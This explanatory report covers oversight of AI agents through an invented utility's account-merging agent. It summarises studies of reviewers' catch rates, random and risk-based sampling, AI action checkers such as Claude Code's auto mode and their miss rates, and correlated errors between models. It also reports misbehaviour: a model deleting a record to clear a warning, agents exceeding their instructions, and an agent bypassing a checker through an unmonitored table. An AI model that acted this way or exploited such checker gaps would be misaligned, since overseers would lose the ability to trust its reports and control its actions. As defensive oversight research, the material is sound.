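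The new display did make people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. They rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the cause was the green ticks beside requirements the agent claimed to have met. The researchers had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so some were wrong. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had so few participants, but a supervisor who feels more confident without being more accurate has less reason to check again.

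A plot of the number of accounts that cover more than one active meter would be a useful equivalent of Ryo's leg plot for the utility's screen. The software can count these accounts directly from the meter table. Removing true duplicates should hardly change the count, while each merger of two different customers adds one. If the agent began to merge every father and son in a district, the line would climb within minutes and the supervisor could stop the job. Merging only the Hales would raise the count by one, which nobody would notice among the landlords and farms that legitimately have several meters.

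## Checking finished work, in full or by sample

A supervisor watching the utility's agent would almost certainly miss one wrong merger among the day's 40,000 repairs. (The utility and its figures are invented.) A reviewer can still find it afterwards, and can compare the record with its earlier version, open the other tables and telephone the customer without delaying the agent. But by then the wrong value is already in use. Staff can undo a merger easily until Friday's billing run, so finding the error on Thursday saves the utility far more than finding it the following Monday.

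### How to check a repair

*Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim, 2026) describes a team of five agents that find and repair faults in data. Their division of labour can serve as a checklist. One agent looks for faults and a second reviews its findings. A third plans the repairs, listing each record to change with its present and proposed values. A fourth carries out the plan on a copy of the data and logs the old and new value of every cell it changes. The fifth compares the copy with the original. It counts rows and columns, confirms that every planned change was made, looks for changes to other cells and newly missing values, and checks that the repaired fields still hold the right kind of value.

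The utility can make most of these comparisons with a database query if it keeps a copy of the table from before the job. The query finds the cells that differ between the old table and the new one and compares them with the cells the agent was supposed to change under the plan. Planned cells that did not change are repairs the agent failed to make, and any other cells that differ are changes outside the plan.

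Suppose the plan was to put 1,200 telephone numbers into one format, and the comparison shows that the agent changed all 1,200, plus two email addresses and a date of birth. A reviewer can look up the three extra changes in a few minutes. Even if all three are harmless, the reviewer now knows that the agent did something nobody asked for. A query can confirm that each telephone number still has the same digits.

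Changes outside the plan are a particular risk when an agent rewrites a whole file. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 language models pairs of editing tasks in which the second reversed the first. In one pair, the model split an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merged the files back into one by date, which should have restored the original. After 20 edits, the three best models, the leading ones in early 2026, had damaged an average of 25% of the content. After the first two edits the damage was only about 5%, so a short trial would have made them look much safer.

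The errors were few but severe, so a reader who samples a few passages of a damaged document could easily miss them. Laban and colleagues gave four of the models tools for editing files and running code, and these models did slightly worse with the tools than without them. The tools were basic, and the models generally did better on program code and databases than on prose. An agent that changes one named cell with a database command cannot accidentally retype the cells around it. It can still write a condition that matches too many rows, but comparing D with P would reveal this too.

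A planned change can also be wrong, so the reviewer has to check where the new value came from. The source might be a form the customer signed, a fitter's report, another table, or only the agent's own inference. Suppose a tired reviewer has approved the merger of the two Robert Hales. The old and new tables differ only as planned, with one account gone and the more recent telephone number in the other. But someone who checks the source will find that only a matching name and address support the claim that the accounts belong to one person, and that the meter table contradicts it.

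The agent's own log can help with this search. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the language model Claude to read the complete logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent had acted on it. The original mistake typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, long before anything visibly went wrong. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend routine checks of intermediate steps.

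These percentages come from a single model's reading of each log. They also cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often a log contains apparent warnings when the result is right. Even so, a reviewer who doubts a value has good reason to look through the log for the step that produced it.

### Why a wrong repair can satisfy every rule

Databases have rules of their own, and it is tempting to treat a repair that satisfies them all as correct. A common type of rule, called a denial constraint, forbids a certain combination of values. For example, the utility might forbid any two rows t₁ and t₂ for which

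t₁.meter = t₂.meter and t₁.address ≠ t₂.address,

because one meter can't be in two places. Suppose the table lists meter 31544 both at 3 Weir Street and at 8 Weir Street. At least one cell must be wrong, but the rule doesn't identify it.

| Possible repair | Cells changed | Satisfies the rule? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the first address to 8 Weir Street | 1 | Yes | No |
| Change the second address to 3 Weir Street | 1 | Yes | No |
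| Change the first meter number to 31454 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Change the second meter number to 31454 | 1 | Yes | Yes, because a clerk had swapped two digits |

Database researchers have long known of this problem. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) points out that removing any one of several sets of records would often make a database consistent again. *Automatic Data Repair* (2023) describes consistency as only a subgoal of removing errors, and adds that organisations often lack an authoritative outside source to check against. Many automatic methods choose the repair that changes the data least, which would not help here because all four repairs change one cell. *Guided Data Repair* (2011) calls this approach risky for critical data such as health records, and recommends that people who know the subject confirm the changes. At Weir Street, the person checking would need to see the fitter's report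 or a photograph of the meter, because the table alone cannot show which repair is correct.

Kashireddy and colleagues observed what language models do when the data doesn't contain the answer. They took 100 records of US emergency calls and planted five faults: two conflicting times for one call, a missing value, one pair of coordinates assigned to different places, a postal code with letters in it, and a stray comma that pushed later values into the wrong columns. GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each tried to find and repair the faults, first alone and then in the five-agent team. The researcher gave hints when a model got stuck and stopped after 15 minutes.

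The missing value was the easiest to find. Every other value in its column was 1, and all four models detected the gap, but none filled it correctly alone. Claude wrote "Unknown". In the team, GPT-4o and GPT-4 filled it with the column's median, which was right only because the column never varied. GPT-5 detected that one pair of coordinates belonged to two places but couldn't correct it, and the other models missed it. No model rebuilt the row with the stray comma, even with hints.

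In one team run, Claude made a more dangerous mistake while trying to repair the postal code. It deleted the whole record of the call, leaving a table that would satisfy a rule that every postal code must be a number. The checking agent noticed the loss because it compared the table with the original. The study was exploratory, with one example of each fault and models that are now old, so it doesn't measure how often current agents make such mistakes. But it does give a reason not to assume a problem is fixed when its warning disappears, because an agent can remove a warning by deleting the data that caused it.

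### How often people find silent errors

A reviewer who knows how to check a repair may still check the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of AI. Some admitted to skipping checks on purpose when little was at stake or when the AI had done well so far. Others realized only later that they had stopped checking, usually when something went visibly wrong.

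The researchers then asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two contained a visible failure that a required automatic check reported, and two contained a silent error that the check did not detect. The researchers told participants that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee a correct program. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent before handing in the result.

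One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total would not be zero. Another program merged overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged classes when one began just as the other ended.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The figure varied greatly with the error. Nine of 12 people corrected the refunds, but only one of 12 corrected the class times. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks:

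| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Corrected the error | 26 |

Participants corrected the remaining two errors without a check aimed at a particular risk. The biggest loss came between the first two stages. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 tasks the checks stayed general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work. At the utility, checking that every field of a merged account has a value would be general, while looking up whether both meters are still in use would be specific. The table also includes five cases in which people saw the evidence but didn't understand it, like a reviewer who reads the Hales' two dates of birth and approves the merger.

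Participants who missed an error were usually confident, choosing 4 or 5 on a five-point scale in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). A utility therefore can't rely on catching such errors by having reviewers refer the cases they feel unsure about. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the 16 people who caught one silent error and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough with the one they caught.

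Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Careful checking probably explains part of the difference, but the longer time also includes correcting the error. Participants also spent 62% of their time not typing in the successful tasks, compared with 43% in the unsuccessful ones. A manager who judges reviewers by their keyboard activity could therefore penalise those who stop to think. Measurements of eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate success from failure.

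Skill in the subject seemed to help more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that the utility should choose reviewers who know how households, meters and bills are connected.

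A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent error came directly after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved one of 11 (9.1%). Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Across all the tasks, people did equally well before and after a visible failure. If the short-lived effect is real, it would help little at the utility, where hundreds of sound repairs usually follow each obvious mistake.

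Results improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second. Between the halves, participants saw their results so far, and some said this made them more suspicious. They checked no more often than before, but they chose better what to check. Practice with the tasks may also have contributed.

A catch rate of 40% is a reasonable but rough figure for the utility's calculations. It may be too high, because participants in the study spent minutes on each program and two-thirds of the programs had faults, while the utility's reviewers have 30 seconds for each check and find almost everything in order. It may be too low for experienced staff checking records they know well. The utility should measure its own rate for each kind of repair, for example by seeding errors, and use that instead.

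### The shortcuts developers take

Professionals have more practice than laboratory participants, but also more to read. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. They rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking at the end. Many relied on shortcuts, but some still checked everything, at least for important code, and one insisted on reading and approving every line.

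They often judged the work by its plan. If the plan looked sound, they assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which is only as reliable as the tests. They also skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries of what it had changed. In areas they didn't know, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and recalled: "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers.

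Each of these shortcuts would let the Hales' merger through. The plan to merge accounts that belong to the same person is sound. The database accepts the result, and a quick look at the merged account shows nothing odd. A reviewer who knows about billing but not meters may leave the question of the second meter to the agent. A second agent might well agree with the first, because it would see the same name and address.

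Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more work than anyone could check in full, and they don't measure how many errors reviewers miss as a result. The laboratory study gives some indication for one shortcut, treating a passed check as proof that the work is correct. All 71 silent errors in that study passed the required check, so a reviewer who relied on it would have missed every one. The list of shortcuts may be incomplete because the interviews date from the summer of 2025 and 12 of the 17 developers, like the researchers, worked for Microsoft.

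The developers also complained that each correction created more work. An agent may change something else while fixing a fault, so they felt they had to review the whole result again. The utility can reduce this work by comparing the corrected table with the version the reviewer last examined. The reviewer then has to read only the cells that changed and those whose meaning depends on them.

### When output outgrows review

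*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company as its output grew beyond what its reviewers could check. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review before being added to the main program. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

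The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of human reviewers to 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so their number rose with the total. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

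Because the number of pull requests also grew, the shares alone understate the increase in unreviewed code. Out of every 100 pull requests at the earlier level, people commented on about 39 and did not review 11 at all. Those 100 grew to 310, of which people commented on about 65 and did not review 99. Reviewers as a group were therefore commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person had reviewed grew about ninefold.

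The consequences for quality are unclear. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These results could mean that the automated reviewers were effective, or that much of the earlier human review had found little. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so these figures would miss unnoticed errors. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. They studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI, so other firms may see a smaller rise in output.

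Similarly, if the utility doubled the number of repairs and its staff reversed no more of them than before, its managers could not tell from that alone whether the extra repairs were safe or the reviewers were finding a smaller share of the errors. To find out, someone would have to examine repairs that nobody had complained about.

### What a random sample finds

The simplest way to do this is to draw finished repairs at random, so that each has the same chance of selection. If a proportion p of repairs is wrong and a reviewer reads n of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong repair is

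1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one repair in 1,000 is wrong, the utility needs to sample 2,995 repairs for a 95% chance of including at least one wrong repair. The reviewer also has to recognise the error. If a share p of repairs are wrong and the reviewer recognises a share c of the wrong repairs they check, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of n is 1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ. At a catch rate of 40%, the sample has to grow to 7,488. This calculation assumes that every wrong repair is equally easy to recognise. If reviewers almost never notice a certain kind of error, as with the class times in the laboratory study, a larger sample will hardly help.

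Suppose the utility's four reviewers spend all of their 24 hours a day on finished repairs, which lets them read 2,880. The result depends heavily on how they choose them:

| What the team reads | Wrong repairs it reads, out of 40 | Wrong repairs it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 2,880 repairs at random | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 2,880 repairs from a risk ranking that puts 60% of the wrong ones in this batch | 24 | 9.6 |
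| All 40,000 repairs, with 56 reviewers | 40 | 16 |

If reviewers catch only 40% of the errors they see, even a complete check leaves 24 errors in the records each day. Four people with a good ranking would catch more than half as many errors as 56 people who read everything. But the 60% is an assumption, and the utility would have to test whether its own ranking comes close to it.

Checking a random sample catches few errors, but it lets the team estimate how many there are. Over 20 days, the team would read 57,600 repairs and find about 23 wrong ones, or 0.04%. Dividing by the catch rate of 40% gives an estimated error rate of 0.1%, or 40 wrong repairs a day. Chance alone leaves a 95% range of about 25 to 60 a day. The estimate also depends on how accurately the team knows the catch rate. If the true rate were only 20%, the same 23 errors would imply 80 wrong repairs a day.

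A day without findings proves very little, because even with 40 wrong repairs among the 40,000, the team would catch none of them on about one day in three. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 2,880 repairs, that is about 42 wrong repairs a day among the 40,000. With a catch rate of 40%, the figure rises to about 104, so the agent could make more than twice as many wrong repairs as the utility believes and still produce a clean audit.

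Random samples are much better at finding a fault that repeats. Suppose the agent has misread a list of streets and now makes the same wrong correction in 1% of all repairs, or 400 a day. A sample of 299 repairs has a 95% chance of containing at least one of these errors. At the 40% catch rate, reviewers need a sample of 748 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Once they catch one, a database query can find every other repair that followed the same pattern. Reviewers should therefore record the kind of error and its cause, as well as the number of errors.

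### Sampling by risk group

A purely random sample of the utility's repairs would contain mostly fixes to postcodes, date formats and stray spaces, and only about 22 of the day's 300 mergers. Dividing the repairs into groups makes sense when the groups differ in error rate or in the harm an error does, and when the software can tell them apart before anyone reads them. Mergers meet both conditions because the software can identify them in advance and 4% of them are wrong, compared with about 0.07% of other repairs.

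Suppose the team reads all 300 mergers and 1,080 other repairs a day, as in the plan described earlier, and chooses the others at random. At a catch rate of 40%, it would find about 96 wrong mergers and six other errors in 20 days. To estimate the total number of wrong repairs a day, the utility has to work out each group separately and add the results:

total = Σ N × x / (n × c),

where N is the number of repairs a day in a group, n the number the team has read over the whole period, x the number it has found to be wrong, and c its catch rate. For the mergers, this gives 300 × 96 / (6,000 × 0.4) = 12. For the rest, it gives 39,700 × 6 / (21,600 × 0.4), or about 28, which makes 40 in all. Someone who simply pooled the 102 errors from 27,600 repairs would arrive at about 370 a day, because the team deliberately read far more mergers than a random sample would contain.

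The estimate for the larger group rests on only six errors, so it is much less certain than the one for mergers. The utility can't get both a precise error rate for all repairs and a thorough check of the dangerous ones from the same hours, so it has to decide which it needs more.

A ranking by risk can also miss a new kind of mistake in repairs that used to be safe, for example after a software update. To find such mistakes, the utility could fill 480 of the 2,880 places in its ranked batch with repairs drawn at random from the rest. In normal times, reviewers would catch an error among these only about once in ten days, and they would miss some errors they would have caught in a fully ranked batch. But if a new fault spoiled 1% of the low-risk repairs, the 480 would include about five spoiled repairs on the first day, and reviewers would probably catch one or two.

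No sample of a practical size gives much protection against a single rare disaster. If the agent wrongly merges the two Robert Hales and makes no similar mistake, a random sample of 2,880 has a 7.2% chance of including that merger. If reviewers catch 40% of the errors they read, the chance that they catch this one is 2.9%. To have a 95% chance of reading it, the team would have to check 38,000 of the day's 40,000 repairs. The team wouldn't see it in the error rate either, because one more wrong repair among 40,000 changes the rate by far less than the audit can detect.

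When a type of repair could do this much harm, as mergers could, the utility should check every repair of that type before the harm can occur. Reviewers who catch 40% of the wrong mergers, though, would still miss about seven of the 12 each day. They would catch more if they had to look up the meters and dates of birth for every merger instead of deciding each time what to check.

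## Having software check before a person does

The utility's four reviewers can read at most 2,880 of the agent's 40,000 repairs a day, but a software checker can read all of them before they reach the database. (The utility and its figures are invented.) The checker can let a repair through, refuse it or pass it to a reviewer. How much this helps depends on which errors the checker can recognise from the information it gets, and on how many correct repairs it also flags.

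### What each kind of checker can see

| Kind of checker | What it examines | The Hales' merger | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database constraint | The values about to be stored | Accepts it, unless someone has written a rule about meters or dates of birth | False values that obey every rule |
| Permission rule | The type of command and its target | Escalates every merger or none | Anything that depends on content |
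| AI model that reads the command | The command and the user's instructions | May accept it, since merging duplicates is the agent's job | Effects that the command doesn't state |
| AI model that reads the effects | What changes when the command runs on a copy | Could notice that one account now covers two active meters | Harm that leaves no trace in the copy |

Fixed rules take almost no computing power to run and give the same answer every time, but someone has to foresee the error and describe it in terms the software can test. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), which compares developers' written security rules with the built-in controls of Claude Code, gives the example "never commit secrets". No permission pattern can enforce this rule, because the patterns do not inspect file contents.

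When someone can state the test exactly, a fixed rule can do better than an AI model. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), language models acting as monitors did little better than guessing on a mismatch that a 20-line program detects. Adding one sentence to their instructions, which asked whether a value was of the right kind for its field, raised the average score of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. Models told exactly what to compare scored nearly 100%. The utility could write a query that stops any merger of two accounts with different dates of birth. This would catch the merger of the Hales' accounts every time, if both dates are in the database. It would also stop some mergers of true duplicates because a clerk had mistyped a date, so the query should escalate the mergers it stops instead of refusing them.

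An AI model can judge cases for which nobody has written a rule. Claude Code's auto mode uses both fixed rules and a model. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, the rules first allow harmless actions, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder. Everything else goes to a model that gives a quick yes or no, and only the actions it flags get a slower second check. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision. But the checker also can't tell whether the agent looked up the number of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up. At the utility, such a checker could not assess the agent's evidence for merging two accounts.

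Running a command on a copy first gives a checker more information. *Shall We Approve?* tests a system that does this, Caper, on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. Each task has a twin with the same command and a harmless tool. Caper's AI model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it was given only the conversation and the command. With a report of what the command had done to the copy, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins and 84.3% of the harmful commands. Asking the model to predict the effects did not reduce the false alarms.

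In one case, a user asked for a routine database migration, but the command also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for Caper to block the command. The researchers who built Caper also built this set of tasks, which suits Caper's strengths. On a broader set, replacing auto mode's own checker with Caper cut the share of tasks that ended in harm only from 14.8% to 10.0%. A trial run on a copy of the utility's tables also can't show a risk to the father's dialysis machine unless someone has recorded the machine there.

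### How often AI checkers are wrong

Anthropic measured auto mode's false alarms on 10,000 real actions by agents its employees were using, and its misses on two smaller sets of dangerous actions.

| Stage | False alarms, real actions | Misses, 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
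| Quick filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the quick filter's false alarms, but it also lets through some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. The miss rate was measured on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases also include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

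In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. Similarly, the utility's instruction to merge duplicates could look like permission to merge the Hales.

An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced much worse results. It gave Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left the target, scope or risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. This was partly because 36.8% of all changes were edits to project files, which the AI model never checks. Of the 160 actions the model did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and flagged 31.9% of the sound ones.

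Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to their harder mix of tasks and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's figures. A miss rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases were tested. Their test also shows how an agent can bypass a checker without meaning to. If the utility's checker examines only merge commands, it will miss an agent that moves the son's meter to the father's account by editing the meter table.

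OpenAI's checker for its coding agent Codex has a similar boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. The checker did not review 9,280 of them because they stayed within a restricted area where the agent may act freely. It reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. In a separate test on artificial cases of agents exceeding their instructions, it refused 90.3%. People can also deliberately mislead such checkers, and neither company presents its checker as a guarantee.

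AI reviewers seem to do worse when the fault is a silent error in finished work. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a program for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels by hand showed that 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed each change at three settings for how much work it does before answering.

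| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all the settings, the models also rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. Two of the researchers work for a company that makes a code-review tool, though the results are unfavourable to such tools. The labels are open to dispute because, for 32 of the 55 changes labelled wrong, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

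OpenAI found that GPT-5, acting as a reviewer, caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole program and run code. The models in the Django study could already do both, but they still didn't use the evidence well.

### What a person adds to a checker

In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, described above, auto mode and the testers judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic reports how much their decisions overlapped, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

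| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The checker alone blocked 937 commands, or 89.0%. If either the checker or the tester could stop a command, they would have blocked 943 between them, or 89.6%. The person therefore adds about half a percentage point. In general, if a checker catches a share a of the dangerous actions and a person catches a share r of those the checker misses, then together they catch

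a + (1 − a) × r.

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so r is 5.2%. They caught 13.6% of all the commands, and at that rate they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the checker missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

This result need not hold for errors that take local knowledge to spot. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own systems, so they had no special knowledge. A reviewer at the utility may know that several houses in Mill Lane have annexes, or may have spoken to both Robert Hales by phone. If the checker catches six of the day's 12 wrong mergers because the records conflict, and reviewers who know the district catch three of the other six, the combined catch rate rises from 50% to 75%. The reviewers would add just as much if they missed every error the checker caught, though their own catch rate would then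 be only 25%.

The utility should therefore measure its reviewers on the wrong mergers that the checker lets through, and do so while they are working with the checker. Nobody in Anthropic's test worked that way, and a reviewer who knows that software has already passed a merger may look at it less closely.

### A comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, would rate 7 out of 10 or higher. Harmful actions in that range that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions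 and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

The comparison uses real work, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference, because Anthropic did not assign sessions to the two methods at random. Auto mode was not yet the default, and people may have kept their riskiest work under manual approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. If many users did the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods were equally safe.

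The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. In an invented example with 1,000 sessions of each kind, six in each group do serious harm. If the safety system flags 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the others, including all the harmful ones, the percentages are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the harm rates are equal. The bias could equally run the other way, but Anthropic doesn't publish the figures that would rule it out. The model that graded the sessions also had to judge what the user had asked for, which is the judgement that auto mode's checker most often got wrong. If both make the same mistake, the grader will miss the harm that the checker let through.

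By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and it conceded in its March post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Some customers add their own fixed rules. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous deletion commands, and that a manager at the health company Garner does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

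### What false alarms cost

Suppose the utility's checker catches 90% of wrong repairs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Of the day's 40 wrong repairs, it flags 36. Of the 39,960 sound ones, it flags 1,998. The reviewers therefore receive 2,034 warnings, of which 36, or 1.8%, are real. With b for the share of repairs that are wrong, c for the catch rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of real warnings is

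bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

Because only one repair in 1,000 is faulty, even a low rate of false alarms can produce far more false warnings than real ones. For at least half of the warnings to be real, the checker could wrongly flag no more than 36 sound repairs a day, or about one in 1,100.

| Checker | Real warnings a day | False warnings a day | Share that are real | Review time at 30 seconds each |
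|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 36 | 1,998 | 1.8% | 17 hours |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 36 | 3,996 | 0.9% | 34 hours |
| Error rates of auto mode's quick filter | 37 | 3,397 | 1.1% | 29 hours |
| Error rates of auto mode's full process | 33 | 160 | 17% | 1.6 hours |

The team has 24 hours of review time a day. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it gets more warnings than it can read. At 5% it can read them all, but that leaves only seven hours for reading mergers, and reading every merger takes 15. The last two rows use the miss rates from Anthropic's 52 real cases and are only an illustration, since a wrong merger may be much harder to recognise than an agent exceeding its instructions. They show why a second look can be worthwhile, because it loses four real warnings a day but spares the reviewers more than 3,200 false ones.

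Even the checker in the first row would help. If reviewers recognise 40% of the wrong repairs they see, they would stop about 14 a day by reading its warnings, compared with about one by reading 2,880 repairs chosen at random. But the checker would flag about 55 sound repairs for every wrong one, so reviewers might start to ignore the warnings, as operators do with constant false alarms, and recognise fewer than 40% of the wrong repairs.

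The utility doesn't have to send every warning to a person. In auto mode, a refusal goes back to the agent, which usually tries a safer method, and a person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The utility could likewise skip doubtful postcode corrections and send only doubtful mergers to a person. A false alarm would then leave an old postcode in place for a while without taking up a reviewer's time. This suits minor corrections, but if the software refused to correct a telephone number, a customer could miss a shut-off warning.

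### When the checker shares the agent's blind spots

A common objection to checkers is that they only move the problem of trust. The utility bought a checker because it couldn't verify the agent's work, and now it has to verify the checker's. The objection is strongest when the agent and the checker tend to make the same mistakes, because the checker will then approve the errors they share.

In software development, AI tools often review code written by an agent from the same product. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) looked at changes that one AI agent had written and another AI tool had reviewed. The reviewer belonged to the same product as the author in 95.7% of cases for GitHub's Copilot, 91.8% for Amazon Q and 0.5% for Claude Code.

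Buying the checker from another company may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, this agreement was stronger between models from the same company or with the same basic design. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

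Adding more checkers runs into the same difficulty. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. They estimated how much independent evidence n judges provide with

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.206, this comes to about 3.5, so even a unanimous vote carried much less evidence than ten independent opinions would. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have done. Adding weaker models to a group of leading ones increased the independent evidence. Even so, the best three alone reached a slightly more accurate majority verdict than the mixed group.

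In the Hales' case, what the checker sees probably matters more than which model it runs on. If it sees only the same name and address as the agent, a checker from any company may conclude that the two accounts belong to one man. A checker that also reads the meter table has evidence that they don't, even if it runs on the same model as the agent. In the tests of Caper, the same model blocked most of the harmless twins without the report of effects and almost none with it.

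The checker should also be separate from the agent. *Shall We Approve?* includes a system that shows the agent a summary of its own changes and lets it undo them. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, but 35.3% of those runs still ended in harm, compared with 7.8% under Caper.

Defenders of checkers reply that software does not get tired. Auto mode blocked the same share of dangerous commands no matter how long the session had lasted, while the testers did worse after many prompts. This consistency is an advantage when there are 40,000 repairs a day, but it also means that the checker repeats its mistakes. If it accepts one father and son as duplicates, it will probably accept most of the others. Once a reviewer finds one such family, the utility can correct the checker permanently by adding a rule about dates of birth.

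## Stopping a system and restoring what it changed

Reviewers and checkers together will still miss some bad repairs, so the utility also needs a way to stop its agent and reverse what it has done. Stopping takes time. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and then do it, and the agent keeps working throughout. If it makes r changes a minute, the number it makes before it stops is

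N = r × (t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act),

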